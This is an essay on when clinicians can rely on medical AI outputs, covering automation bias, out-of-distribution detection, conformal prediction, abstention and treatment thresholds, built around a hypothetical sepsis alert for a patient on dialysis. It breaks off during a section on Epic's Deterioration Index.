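Familiarity with AI offers limited protection. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, and by 9 points among 78 who had. Formal training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version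 contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

The harm looks much smaller when the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those, a pathologist who had been right without the model switched to its wrong answer. Overall, the model's help improved more diagnoses than it worsened.

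The same trial is less reassuring about whether review catches errors. Pathologists agreed with the model in 93 of the 120 cases it got wrong. In 81 of those, they had also been wrong without it, so the model hadn't misled them. They couldn't correct it because they found the same cases hard.

In another experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice from the AI at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

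The number of patients harmed by wrong advice depends on how often the model is wrong and how often doctors follow it when it is. In the lung trial, the model was wrong about 2% of the time. A hospital that doesn't know the operating conditions of its sepsis alert can't assume a rate that low for every group of patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but a doctor has no equally quick way to confirm sepsis, so doctors may follow wrong alerts more often than the pathologists in the trial followed wrong diagnoses.

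### Following the model before checking it

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it helps to warn doctors that a model hasn't been tested on patients like theirs. In the study, 32 physicians considered 12 versions of an invented patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and chose between two treatments, red and blue. They first saw results from a simulated trial in which patients on red lived longer without their cancer getting worse. Then they saw a simulated model's predictions for the patient and chose again. Only afterward did they learn how well the model had performed and whether its training data included similar patients.

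At the second step, 21 of the 32 switched to blue in one version, where the model predicted no benefit from red. In another version, where the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 switched. At that point they knew nothing about how the model had been built or tested.

One version resembles the case of the woman on dialysis. The patient had chronic kidney disease and was too unwell to have joined the trial, and the model's training data included nobody like him. After seeing the model's prediction, 23 physicians switched to blue. Only three changed their choice when they learned about this gap, although the group's confidence fell. In an interview afterwards, one physician called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance", while another trusted the model more because it was "being honest".

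Not all of these choices can fairly be called mistakes. The trial hadn't included anyone like this patient either, so staying with red had no firm basis. The study also didn't let physicians ask for more tests or a colleague's opinion. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the predictions seem more relevant than they were. The sample was small, and all the physicians were 40 or younger. In another version with the same gap in the training data, nine physicians changed their choice after the warning, so such information isn't always useless.

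Still, a hospital shouldn't expect much from a note beside the sepsis alert saying that nobody has tested the alert on dialysis patients. The note would probably make some doctors less confident. It might work better if staff read it before they see the score, and Hussain and colleagues suggest a similar order for software that displays predictions.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague?

Philosophers and regulators have proposed several rules for doctors who disagree with a model. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use an invented case to criticise three of them. A 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, who has examined the patient and heard their fears about bleeding, would rather monitor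 the patient without treatment.

Some philosophers think Dr Parker should defer, because the system is at least as accurate as a doctor. Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy is only one consideration, and that the system has no information about what the patient has told her. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization instead emphasise a doctor's power to overrule. But that power doesn't help Dr Parker decide when to use it. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel would have her consult a second physician whenever she disagrees with the system. That takes time, and the second physician might recommend yet another treatment.

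The second-opinion rule also relies on agreement being safe. If a doctor wrongly suspects sepsis and a false alert goes off, each error seems to support the other, which researchers call false confirmation. The lung pathology trial suggests that when a model is wrong, clinicians can often share its error.

Pozzi and colleagues recommend that doctors first work out what a disagreement with the system is about. Dr Parker may have evidence that the system lacks, or she may weigh the risks of bleeding and clotting differently. Depending on the answer, she could order another test, reconsider her own view or choose a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. They reject a single procedure for all cases.

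This is sensible advice for the doctor treating the woman on dialysis. The disagreement in her case is about evidence, and the doctor can look for signs of infection that dialysis doesn't affect. A compromise treatment makes less sense, because half a dose of antibiotics could fail to treat sepsis and still expose her to side effects.

However, the advice works best when a disagreement is evidence that the doctor may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues assume a system that performs about as well as clinicians, so its disagreement is a good reason for Dr Parker to think again. A model that does little better than chance for dialysis patients will disagree with a competent doctor very often, and most of those disagreements will be noise. The doctor can't tell whether a disagreement is a good reason to reconsider without knowing how the model performs for such patients.

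### Who is responsible for catching errors?

In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to relying on doctors in this way. They describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the output, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may face a legal claim if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

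The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't reliably detect the errors of a system they can't inspect.

The experiments with wrong advice largely support them. A vendor that hasn't tested its alert on dialysis patients can't close that gap by adding "use clinical judgement" to the leaflet, because the doctor would need the missing results to judge well. Review is still worth having even if it misses some errors. In the lung trial, pathologists didn't accept 27 wrong outputs that would have gone through without review.

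### Where review does help

Physicians and models can do better together when they have different strengths. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on easier X-rays, and physicians were more accurate on difficult ones. The model was often right when physicians were unsure, and physicians did better when the model was unsure.

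Giving doctors a good model doesn't guarantee this benefit. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so the doctors evidently failed to use much of its advice. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with their usual resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians and AI together still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

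Written cases put doctors at a disadvantage because everyone gets the same facts. On a ward, the doctor can see that the woman on dialysis is alert and chatting, or that the skin around her dialysis line is red and hot. The sepsis software may have neither fact. A doctor's review is most likely to help when it adds information like this, and least likely to help when the doctor has to guess from the same numbers whether the model's output is wrong.

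Doctors in real clinics may also be less suggestible than those in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who hadn't, so the specialists don't seem to have copied the chatbot. But the comparison didn't test how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

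The study of chest X-rays also compared ways of dividing the work. When the model read each X-ray first and passed those with low confidence scores to a physician, the results were better than either the model or the physician achieved alone. Physicians no longer had to work out when to distrust the model, because its confidence scores determined which cases they saw. This works only if the model gives low confidence scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it gave the woman on dialysis a high confidence score, no physician would review her case.

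## Can the model itself signal that it is outside its range?

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the current case resembles its training data. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the instrument visible in video frames of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper in footage like its training data, its average confidence was 79%. They then gave it frames from kidney operations on pigs, done with a surgical robot whose instruments were not in the training data. It labelled some of these instruments as graspers too, with an average confidence of 94%.

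Developers have therefore tried to build better warnings into the software. It can measure how unusual a patient's data are, return a set of possible answers instead of one, or answer only the cases it handles well and leave the rest to a clinician.

### Detecting unfamiliar patients

Out-of-distribution detection calculates how far a new patient's data lie from the training data and compares the result with a cut-off. If the distance is too great, the clinician sees a warning, or no score at all. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

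$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the patient's list of measurements, μ is the average training patient, and Σ records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. Creatinine and urea, for instance, usually rise together because the kidneys remove both. Suppose their correlation among the training patients is 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. A patient two standard deviations above average on creatinine and two below on urea has a distance of about 8.9, although neither result is unusual by itself.

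If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 5% of the training patients will have a distance above 2.45. A cut-off there will flag the second patient, but also about one ordinary patient in 20. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a study of a model that classifies DNA samples, uses a stricter rule and flags only samples beyond the whole range of distances in its reference group. With neural networks, developers usually measure distance between the network's internal summaries of the cases, because the raw pixels of two similar scans can differ greatly.

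Like critics of the Validation View, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) think high average accuracy doesn't justify relying on an individual prediction. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, they describe software that finds the training cases within a set distance of the new one. If these all belong to the class the model predicts, the software labels the prediction "I know". If they are mixed, the label is "I may know", and if there are none, it is "I don't know". The labels depend heavily on the distance chosen, because a tiny one makes every case "I don't know" and a huge one makes every case "I may know".

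Detectors do well when new images differ greatly from familiar ones. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, distance scores readily separated X-rays of other bones from chest X-rays, a distinction radiographers rarely need help making. The changes that matter in hospitals are usually subtler. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images, including microscope slides of tumours. When the slides came from a different scanner, 23 of the detectors had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.60 for telling them from familiar slides, so most were hardly better than guessing.

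The remaining detector scored 0.99. It uses the early layers of the network, which respond to edges and colours, so it easily detects a new scanner. It did much worse when the tumour type changed but the scanner and laboratory stayed the same, which is arguably the more dangerous case. Its developers had also tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital can't collect for a problem it hasn't met yet.

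Detectors of this kind examine only the inputs, so they cannot detect a concept shift, in which the data look normal but mean something different. Sepsis can make the kidneys fail, so the training data probably include plenty of patients with creatinine as high as that of the woman on dialysis, many of whom had sepsis. If the software has no record of her dialysis, her data will resemble theirs and the detector will give no warning. Under the scheme of Virani and colleagues, her false alert might even be labelled "I know".

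### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it works with any model. It needs a calibration set of patients whose outcomes are known and whom the developers didn't use for training. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, describe the standard procedure, which for the sepsis software would run as follows:

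1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.10.
2. For each calibration patient, take the probability the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. The resulting score is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 patients, this is the 90th score. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, list every answer whose score would be *q* or lower.

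If *q* is 0.7, the list includes any answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The clinician sees "sepsis" for a patient with an 80% risk, "no sepsis" for one with a 12% risk, and both answers for one with a 40% risk. If *q* were 0.4, a patient with a 50% risk would get an empty list, because neither answer would reach the required 0.6.

The guarantee is that the list *C*(*X*) contains the true answer *Y* with at least the chosen probability:

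$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The 90% guarantee relies on the new patient being exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that shuffling the order of all 100 patients would not change the probabilities. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the list includes the true answer. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model returns both answers more often.

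### An average guarantee

The 90% is an average over all patients. If the list contains the true answer for 92% of the patients who aren't on dialysis and 52% of the twentieth who are, the guarantee still holds:

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52 = 0.874 + 0.026 = 0.90$$

The reference class problem therefore remains, as it did for the model's accuracy. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to patients who get a single answer. A list with both answers can't be wrong, so if 40% of patients get both, the answers for the other 60% need to be right only 83% of the time for the total to reach 90%. A doctor who takes a single answer of "no sepsis" to be 90% certain has misunderstood the guarantee.

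The average can also hide poor results for the patients who matter most, as it would for a sepsis program that never flagged anyone. A similar problem arose when You and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, using records of 106,488 patients from 82 US hospitals. With one of their models, the lists contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients overall, close to the 90% target, but for only 16.1% of those who died.

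Calibrating separately by outcome and level of risk corrected this, raising coverage of the deaths to 90.8%. But the software then returned both "survives" and "dies" for 63.7% of patients. That may accurately reflect what the model can do, but it would be of little use to a doctor.

A hospital can also calibrate separately for a group it has reason to worry about, and the guarantee then applies to that group. This would help dialysis patients if the records identify enough of them. With α at 0.10, the procedure needs at least nine calibration patients in a group. If the hospital has only three who are on dialysis and take steroids, step 3 requires a fourth score that doesn't exist, so the procedure returns both answers for every such patient. This is safer than a confident guess, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between the two answers.

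### Guarantees in a new hospital

A hospital loses exchangeability when it buys a model calibrated elsewhere. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the conformal prediction guarantee can fail when a clinic changes how it acquires images, and also when only the frequency of each disease changes.

How far coverage falls short of its target varies. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models for kidney disease were meant to include the true answer in their predictions for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% of patients in their original data, but for only 22% to 25% in records from a different hospital. Two of the models gave nearly every patient at that hospital a single answer, which was wrong about three times in four. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular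 Subtype Classification* reports a smaller shortfall with pancreatic cancers. Coverage reached only about 85% against a target of 95%, and a version of the method that tries to correct for differences between the groups did no better.

*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* reports an encouraging result. A lymphoma model misclassified 129 of 789 outside samples, and conformal prediction marked 112 of those errors as uncertain. The outside samples differed measurably from the original ones, but apparently not in a way that made the method fail.

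The kidney paper treats the collapse in coverage as a useful alarm because it shows that the model is outside its valid domain. But a hospital can calculate coverage only after it knows which patients had the disease. The alarm therefore comes from a local validation study, and would come too late to help the first patients whom the software misjudges.

Recalibrating on new data can restore the guarantee. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 90.2% against a 90% target on blood cell images from an outside collection, after recalibration on 1,000 labelled images from that collection. So a hospital that wants a guarantee for its own patients has to gather outcomes for a sample of them. Even then, a good result for a whole hospital group can mislead, because You and colleagues found that coverage above target at one hospital could offset a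 shortfall at another.

### Letting the model abstain

A model that abstains answers only where its error rate is acceptably low and passes all other patients to a clinician. Somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SA-ROC, that begins with that decision.

The hospital sets a minimum positive predictive value for ruling a disease in. It also sets a minimum negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease, for ruling one out. The method then tests every possible cut-off on past local cases. The rule-in zone starts at the lowest cut-off where the patients at or above it, as a group, meet the first minimum. The rule-out zone extends up to the highest cut-off where the patients below it, as a group, meet the second. Patients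 between the two zones are in the grey zone, and a clinician must review them.

Kim and colleagues applied this to two FDA-cleared mammography products, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them from women with cancer. One product had an AUC of 0.928 and the other 0.882. With both targets at 100%, the product with the higher AUC could rule out 167 mammograms and the other 290.

When the target is 100% sensitivity, a model with a higher AUC can rule out fewer patients, because a single low-scoring cancer can eliminate the rule-out zone. Suppose one model scores nine cancers above every healthy scan and a tenth below all of them. Its AUC is 0.90, but it can't safely rule out anyone. A second model scores every cancer above 80% of the healthy scans and below the rest. Its AUC is only 0.80, but it can clear 80% of healthy women. The AUC doesn't capture this difference because it averages over all pairs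 of cancer and healthy scans.

At this setting, neither product cleared a woman with cancer, because the method lowers the cut-off until no cancers remain below it. The paper calls the product with the higher AUC "operationally less safe" only because it left more healthy scans for radiologists to read. At targets below 95%, that product was the more efficient of the two.

The 100% figure also applies only to these mammograms. If the next woman with cancer is exchangeable with the 400 in the study, there is a 1 in 401 chance that her score will be lower than all of theirs and that the software will clear her. The chance could be higher at another hospital. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest cut-offs depend on very few cases, and that their zones will change with prevalence, which was 40% in their data and is far lower in ordinary screening.

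A target can be meaningless if whoever sets it ignores prevalence. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, software could achieve a 95% negative predictive value by ruling out sepsis in everyone. The targets are also averages, so a patient just under the rule-out cut-off may have a much higher risk than the average for the rule-out zone.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) suggests, based on calculations from mammography data, that an AI that decides only the clearest cases and abstains on the rest can improve radiologists' results even where it is no better than they are. One possible reason is that radiologists in the SA-ROC study were least accurate on the scans that the software rated most clearly healthy, because they often flagged those scans as suspicious.

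All of this assumes that the scores mean the same thing in a new setting. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) examined all three kinds of warning after a change of equipment. They developed a model on images taken mainly with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, and tested it on smartphone photographs.

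| | Original images | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Share of cases the model answered | 32% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on the cases it answered | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Abstention partly worked, since the model answered about a third as many cases, but the error rate among the cases it answered rose from 2.1% to 7.0%. A clinic that had accepted the model because of its 97.9% accuracy would have seen more than three times the error rate it expected, all in cases the software had marked as safe. In a test on a different set of skin images, the model's detector was poor at identifying diagnoses that were not in its training.

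### What a warning, or its absence, justifies

Most tests of detectors measure how well they flag unusual data, but clinicians would rather know how well they flag mistakes. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested how well mistakes could be detected in software already used to outline the liver on CT scans. Three readers reviewed its outlines on scans of 100 patients from 69 outside sites and found five failures. Of three warning methods based on the model's confidence, one caught two of the failures, another caught one, and the third caught none.

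The best warning method compared outlines drawn by five versions of the model, each trained on a different part of the data, and gave a warning when they disagreed. It caught all five failures but also gave warnings for 22 of the 95 good outlines, about twice the rate of false warnings on scans from the developers' own hospital. A warning therefore raised the probability of a failure from 5% to 19% (5 of 27). An outline that triggers a warning is still probably fine, but someone should check it.

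For the sepsis alert, a warning means the doctor shouldn't apply the published sensitivity and specificity to this patient. That leaves no support for the 30% probability of sepsis after an alert or the 1.2% after no alert, so a low score with a warning shouldn't reassure the doctor. The doctor should instead judge the risk from the ward's usual rate of sepsis and the patient's own condition.

Not all medical software signals when it is outside its range, but COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, is designed to. It compares each patient with stored examples of people with and without sepsis, and marks the result "indeterminate" if the patient resembles neither group closely enough. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a check on the model's "conditions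 for use". COMPOSER marked roughly 20% of readings as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. But Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting the category so that, for example, staff might order more blood tests for a patient with too little data.

COMPOSER has since gone into use. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* links its introduction in two emergency departments to a 17% relative fall in in-hospital deaths from sepsis. According to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024), the study compared patients before and after the introduction, so other changes over those years may have contributed to the fall. This comparison also can't separate the benefit of the "indeterminate"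 label from that of the alerts.

The absence of a warning is harder to interpret. In the liver study, none of the 73 outlines without a warning was a failure, but with so few outlines, the true failure rate could be as high as 4%, barely below the 5% among all the outside scans. A low published miss rate may also mislead if it is a share of all scans rather than of errors. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that a monitor tested on more than 2,900 CT scans failed to detect a wrong output in 4% of cases. If that means 4% of all scans, and the main model is wrong on about 10% of them, the monitor misses two in five errors.

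A warning system is itself a diagnostic test, with its own sensitivity, specificity and operating conditions. If it has caught most of the model's errors in similar patients, the absence of a warning is a good reason to rely on the model's published record. Otherwise, the absence of a warning means only that nothing the software measures looked unusual. If the alert goes off for the woman on dialysis without a warning, her doctor would need to know how often the warning appears when the alert is wrong about dialysis patients. To find out, the hospital would have to test the alert on dialysis patients, and that test would itself show how far to trust the alert for her.

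## When is it reasonable to act on the output anyway?

When a sepsis alert goes off, the doctor has to decide what to do before anyone can study how often the alert is wrong. Doing nothing is a bad choice if the patient has sepsis. The doctor can sometimes still act reasonably on the alert, because some decisions need much less accuracy than others.

### The treatment threshold

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treatment does more good than harm when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

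$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. In the sepsis example, suppose that antibiotics seriously harm 1 in every 100 people who take them, and save 10 in every 100 patients with sepsis from serious harm. (These figures are also invented.) Then *H* is 1 per 100 and *B* is 10 − 1 = 9 per 100, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among patients whose probability of sepsis is just above 10%, about nine in ten don't have it, but the expected benefit of treating the one who does outweighs the expected harm to the other nine.

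The threshold depends on the patient's values as well as on the drug. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If the woman on dialysis minds the harms of treatment twice as much, *H* rises to 2, *B* falls to 8 and her threshold is 20%. They also point out that doctors can't know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm one patient, so they have to use averages from trials. Those averages may not fit her, since antibiotics that leave the body through the kidneys could harm her more than they would most people.

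The threshold also depends on what the model predicts. The formula separates having the disease from being harmed by it, but some models predict the harm itself. Suppose 40 in every 100 untreated patients with sepsis come to serious harm, and antibiotics reduce that by a quarter, to 30. For a model that predicts serious harm, Djulbegovic and colleagues would divide the risk from treatment by this relative reduction, which gives a threshold of 0.01/0.25, or 4%. A doctor who applied the 10% threshold to such a model would withhold antibiotics from patients with a predicted risk between 4% and 10%, even though the drugs would help these patients on average. Disease and harm are hard to separate in sepsis, because its definition includes organ damage that prompt treatment may prevent.

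### How accurate does the alert have to be?

On the ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, the vendor's figures imply a risk of about 30% after an alert. If the alert's sensitivity is really 0.40 and its specificity 0.85, the risk is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.05}{0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.95} \approx 0.12$$

If the alert carries no information at all, the risk stays at 5%.

| What is true of the alert | Risk of sepsis after an alert | Risk of sepsis without one |
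|---|---|---|
| The vendor's figures hold | 30% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity 0.40, specificity 0.85 | 12% | 3.6% |
| It carries no information | 5% | 5% |

With a threshold of 10%, the doctor should treat a flagged patient whether the vendor's figures or the poorer ones hold. The decision stays the same even if sensitivity falls by half and false alarms rise by half, and it would change only if the alert were close to useless.

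To raise a 5% risk of sepsis to 10%, the alert has to go off about 2.1 times as often in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. It goes off 8 times as often by the vendor's figures and 2.7 times as often by the poorer figures. A doctor who is confident that the true ratio is above 2.1 doesn't need to know the sensitivity or specificity to conclude that the alert raises the risk above 10%.

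Real products can fall below that limit. Patel and colleagues list a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% for the first Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan, a ratio of 1.9. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, a flagged patient's risk would be about 9%, just below the threshold. If only 1% had sepsis, the ratio would need to be 11, so even the vendor's figures wouldn't justify giving antibiotics based on the alert alone.

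### When there is no alert

Now suppose the alert hasn't gone off, and a nurse who has been checking the patient every hour wants to know whether it is safe to stop. Suppose also that stopping is acceptable only if the risk of sepsis is below 2%. By the same formula, this threshold means that an extra check does 49 times as much good for a patient with sepsis as it does harm to a patient without it.

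For a patient without an alert, the risk is 1.2% under the vendor's figures, so the nurse could stop, but 3.6% under the poorer figures, so the nurse should carry on. A hospital that doesn't know which figures are right can therefore justify treating flagged patients but not standing down for the others. If specificity is 0.90, treating after an alert requires a sensitivity of about 21%, while standing down without one requires about 65%.

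The harm from poor sensitivity depends on how a hospital uses the software. If staff keep up their usual checks and treat the alert as an extra prompt, it helps fewer patients than they hoped. But if the hospital cuts back those checks because it has the alert, staff miss patients they would once have found.

### Choosing when the answer depends on the unknown

If there is a real chance that an alert is uninformative, the doctor can't be sure that treating a flagged patient does more good than harm. The economist Charles Manski, who has studied decisions like this, argues in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity* (2013) that clinical guidelines try to recommend the best possible care, but that partial knowledge usually makes it impossible to identify that care.

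Manski (2024) recommends that the doctor first discard any dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If the doctor could rule out an uninformative alert, withholding antibiotics would be dominated, and not knowing the true error rate wouldn't matter. If more than one action remains, the doctor has to choose among them, and Manski thinks there are several reasonable ways to do this but no optimal one.

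The methods are easier to compare by the number of patients harmed. The table covers 100 flagged patients and leaves out harm that would happen whatever the doctor did.

| What is true of the alert | Serious harms if all 100 get antibiotics | Serious harms if none do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's figures hold | 1 | 3.0 |
| Sensitivity 0.40, specificity 0.85 | 1 | 1.2 |
| It carries no information | 1 | 0.5 |

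One method is to average over the possibilities, weighting each by how plausible it seems. With equal weights, withholding antibiotics leads to about 1.6 harms and giving them leads to 1, so the doctor should treat. Another is to choose the option with the least harm in the worst case. That is also treatment, which leads to at most 1 harm, while withholding could lead to 3. The third is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the extra harm compared with the choice that would have been best. The largest possible regret is 0.5 harms after treating and 2.0 after withholding, so the doctor should again treat.

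These rules can disagree about the woman on dialysis. Her doctor has good reasons to think that the vendor's figures don't apply to her, which leaves only the lower two rows of the table. Weighting those rows equally gives an average of about 0.9 harms for withholding antibiotics, slightly better than the 1 for treatment. Withholding also has the lower maximum regret (0.2 against 0.5). But treatment is better in the worst case, with 1 harm rather than 1.2.

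Each method has a weakness. Averaging requires weights, and two sensible doctors could choose different ones. Guarding against the worst case ignores how unlikely that case is. Oddly, it also leads the doctor here to act as if the vendor were right, because the worst case for an untreated patient is that the alert is as good as the vendor reported. Minimising regret depends heavily on which possibilities are on the list, as the dialysis example shows. Manski still finds minimising regret attractive because it aims for a decision close to the best one in every case. He notes that research on medical decisions has mostly relied on averaging.

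For a single patient, averaging seems the most defensible of the three, provided the doctor checks how much the answer depends on the weights. If the alert is either as good as the vendor reported or useless, treatment is the better choice as long as the vendor's figures have at least about a one in five chance of being right. Many doctors could judge whether the probability is above one in five, even though few could give an exact number.

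### What makes acting easier to justify

Often the doctor can order a test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's paper sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

A good follow-up test can make the alert's error rate irrelevant to the decision. For example, a quick, harmless blood test might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. After an alert and a positive result, the risk of sepsis would be 65% if the vendor's figures hold, 39% if the poorer ones do and 19% if the alert is useless. After an alert and a negative result, it would be 5%, 1.7% or 0.7%. Every positive result is above the 10% threshold and every negative one is below it, so the doctor can decide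 what to do without knowing how accurate the alert is. This works only if the test and the alert don't make the same mistakes. A test that relied on white cells could be misled by the woman's steroids in the same way as the alert. Her doctor would also need to know that the test works in dialysis patients.

*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* shows that when the probability of disease is unclear, people who dislike unknown probabilities find testing more attractive if they would otherwise leave the patient untreated, and less attractive if they would otherwise treat.

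Evidence that doesn't come from the software can also be enough to justify treatment. If the skin around the woman's dialysis line is red and hot, her doctor might put the risk of infection well above 10% before looking at the alert. Antibiotics would then be reasonable even if the alert were useless.

An easy or reversible action has a low risk threshold. Taking blood for cultures might be worthwhile at a risk of 1%, and a doctor can stop antibiotics after two days if the cultures are negative. But a low threshold doesn't mean that the alert is useful. If the alert carries no information, flagged and unflagged patients both have a 5% risk, and cultures are worth taking from all of them or from none. Even an easy action can become a burden on staff when they have to repeat it for 135 flagged patients in every 1,000.

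Waiting for a test is riskier when a case is urgent, so the doctor has more reason to treat at once. Urgency doesn't make the alert more accurate, though people under pressure may act as though it did.

### Do doctors know their own error rates?

Without the alert, doctors would still have to decide whom to treat, usually without knowing their own accuracy. Rejecting any advice whose error rate is unknown would therefore mean rejecting most doctors' advice too. Mishra's philosophy thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, describes a model for diagnosing children's illnesses that did better than junior doctors and worse than senior ones. A doctor who disagrees with the model needs to know which group their own accuracy is closer to, and Mishra suggests that hospitals might have to test doctors directly to find out.

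Rejecting an AI system out of distrust for machine learning can also lead to more deaths. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system based on nurses' notes. In the units that used it, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of about one death per 250 patients.

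The critics have two good replies. The first, which *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes, is that a more accurate tool doesn't necessarily lead to healthier patients, because people respond differently to a computer's output than to their own judgement. The right comparison is therefore between doctors who have the alert and doctors who don't, which is what the trial measured. The second is that the trial tested only one system. The trial is a reason to use that system and others with similar evidence, but it provides very little evidence about untested alerts.

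A flaw in widely sold software also affects every hospital that installs it, while one doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues with different blind spots may notice it. So the comparison with doctors shows that it is unreasonable to demand a fully known error rate before using a model at all, but it doesn't justify trusting a model by default when its error rate is unknown.

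### The Deterioration Index in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, many American hospitals had to decide at once whether to act on Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on more than 100,000 hospital stays between 2012 and 2016, before Covid-19 existed. *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020), a report by the health news outlet STAT reposted on the blog Awesome Capital, found dozens of hospitals using the index for Covid-19 patients. Epic had compared Covid-19 with other respiratory illnesses in its data and concluded that they looked alike.

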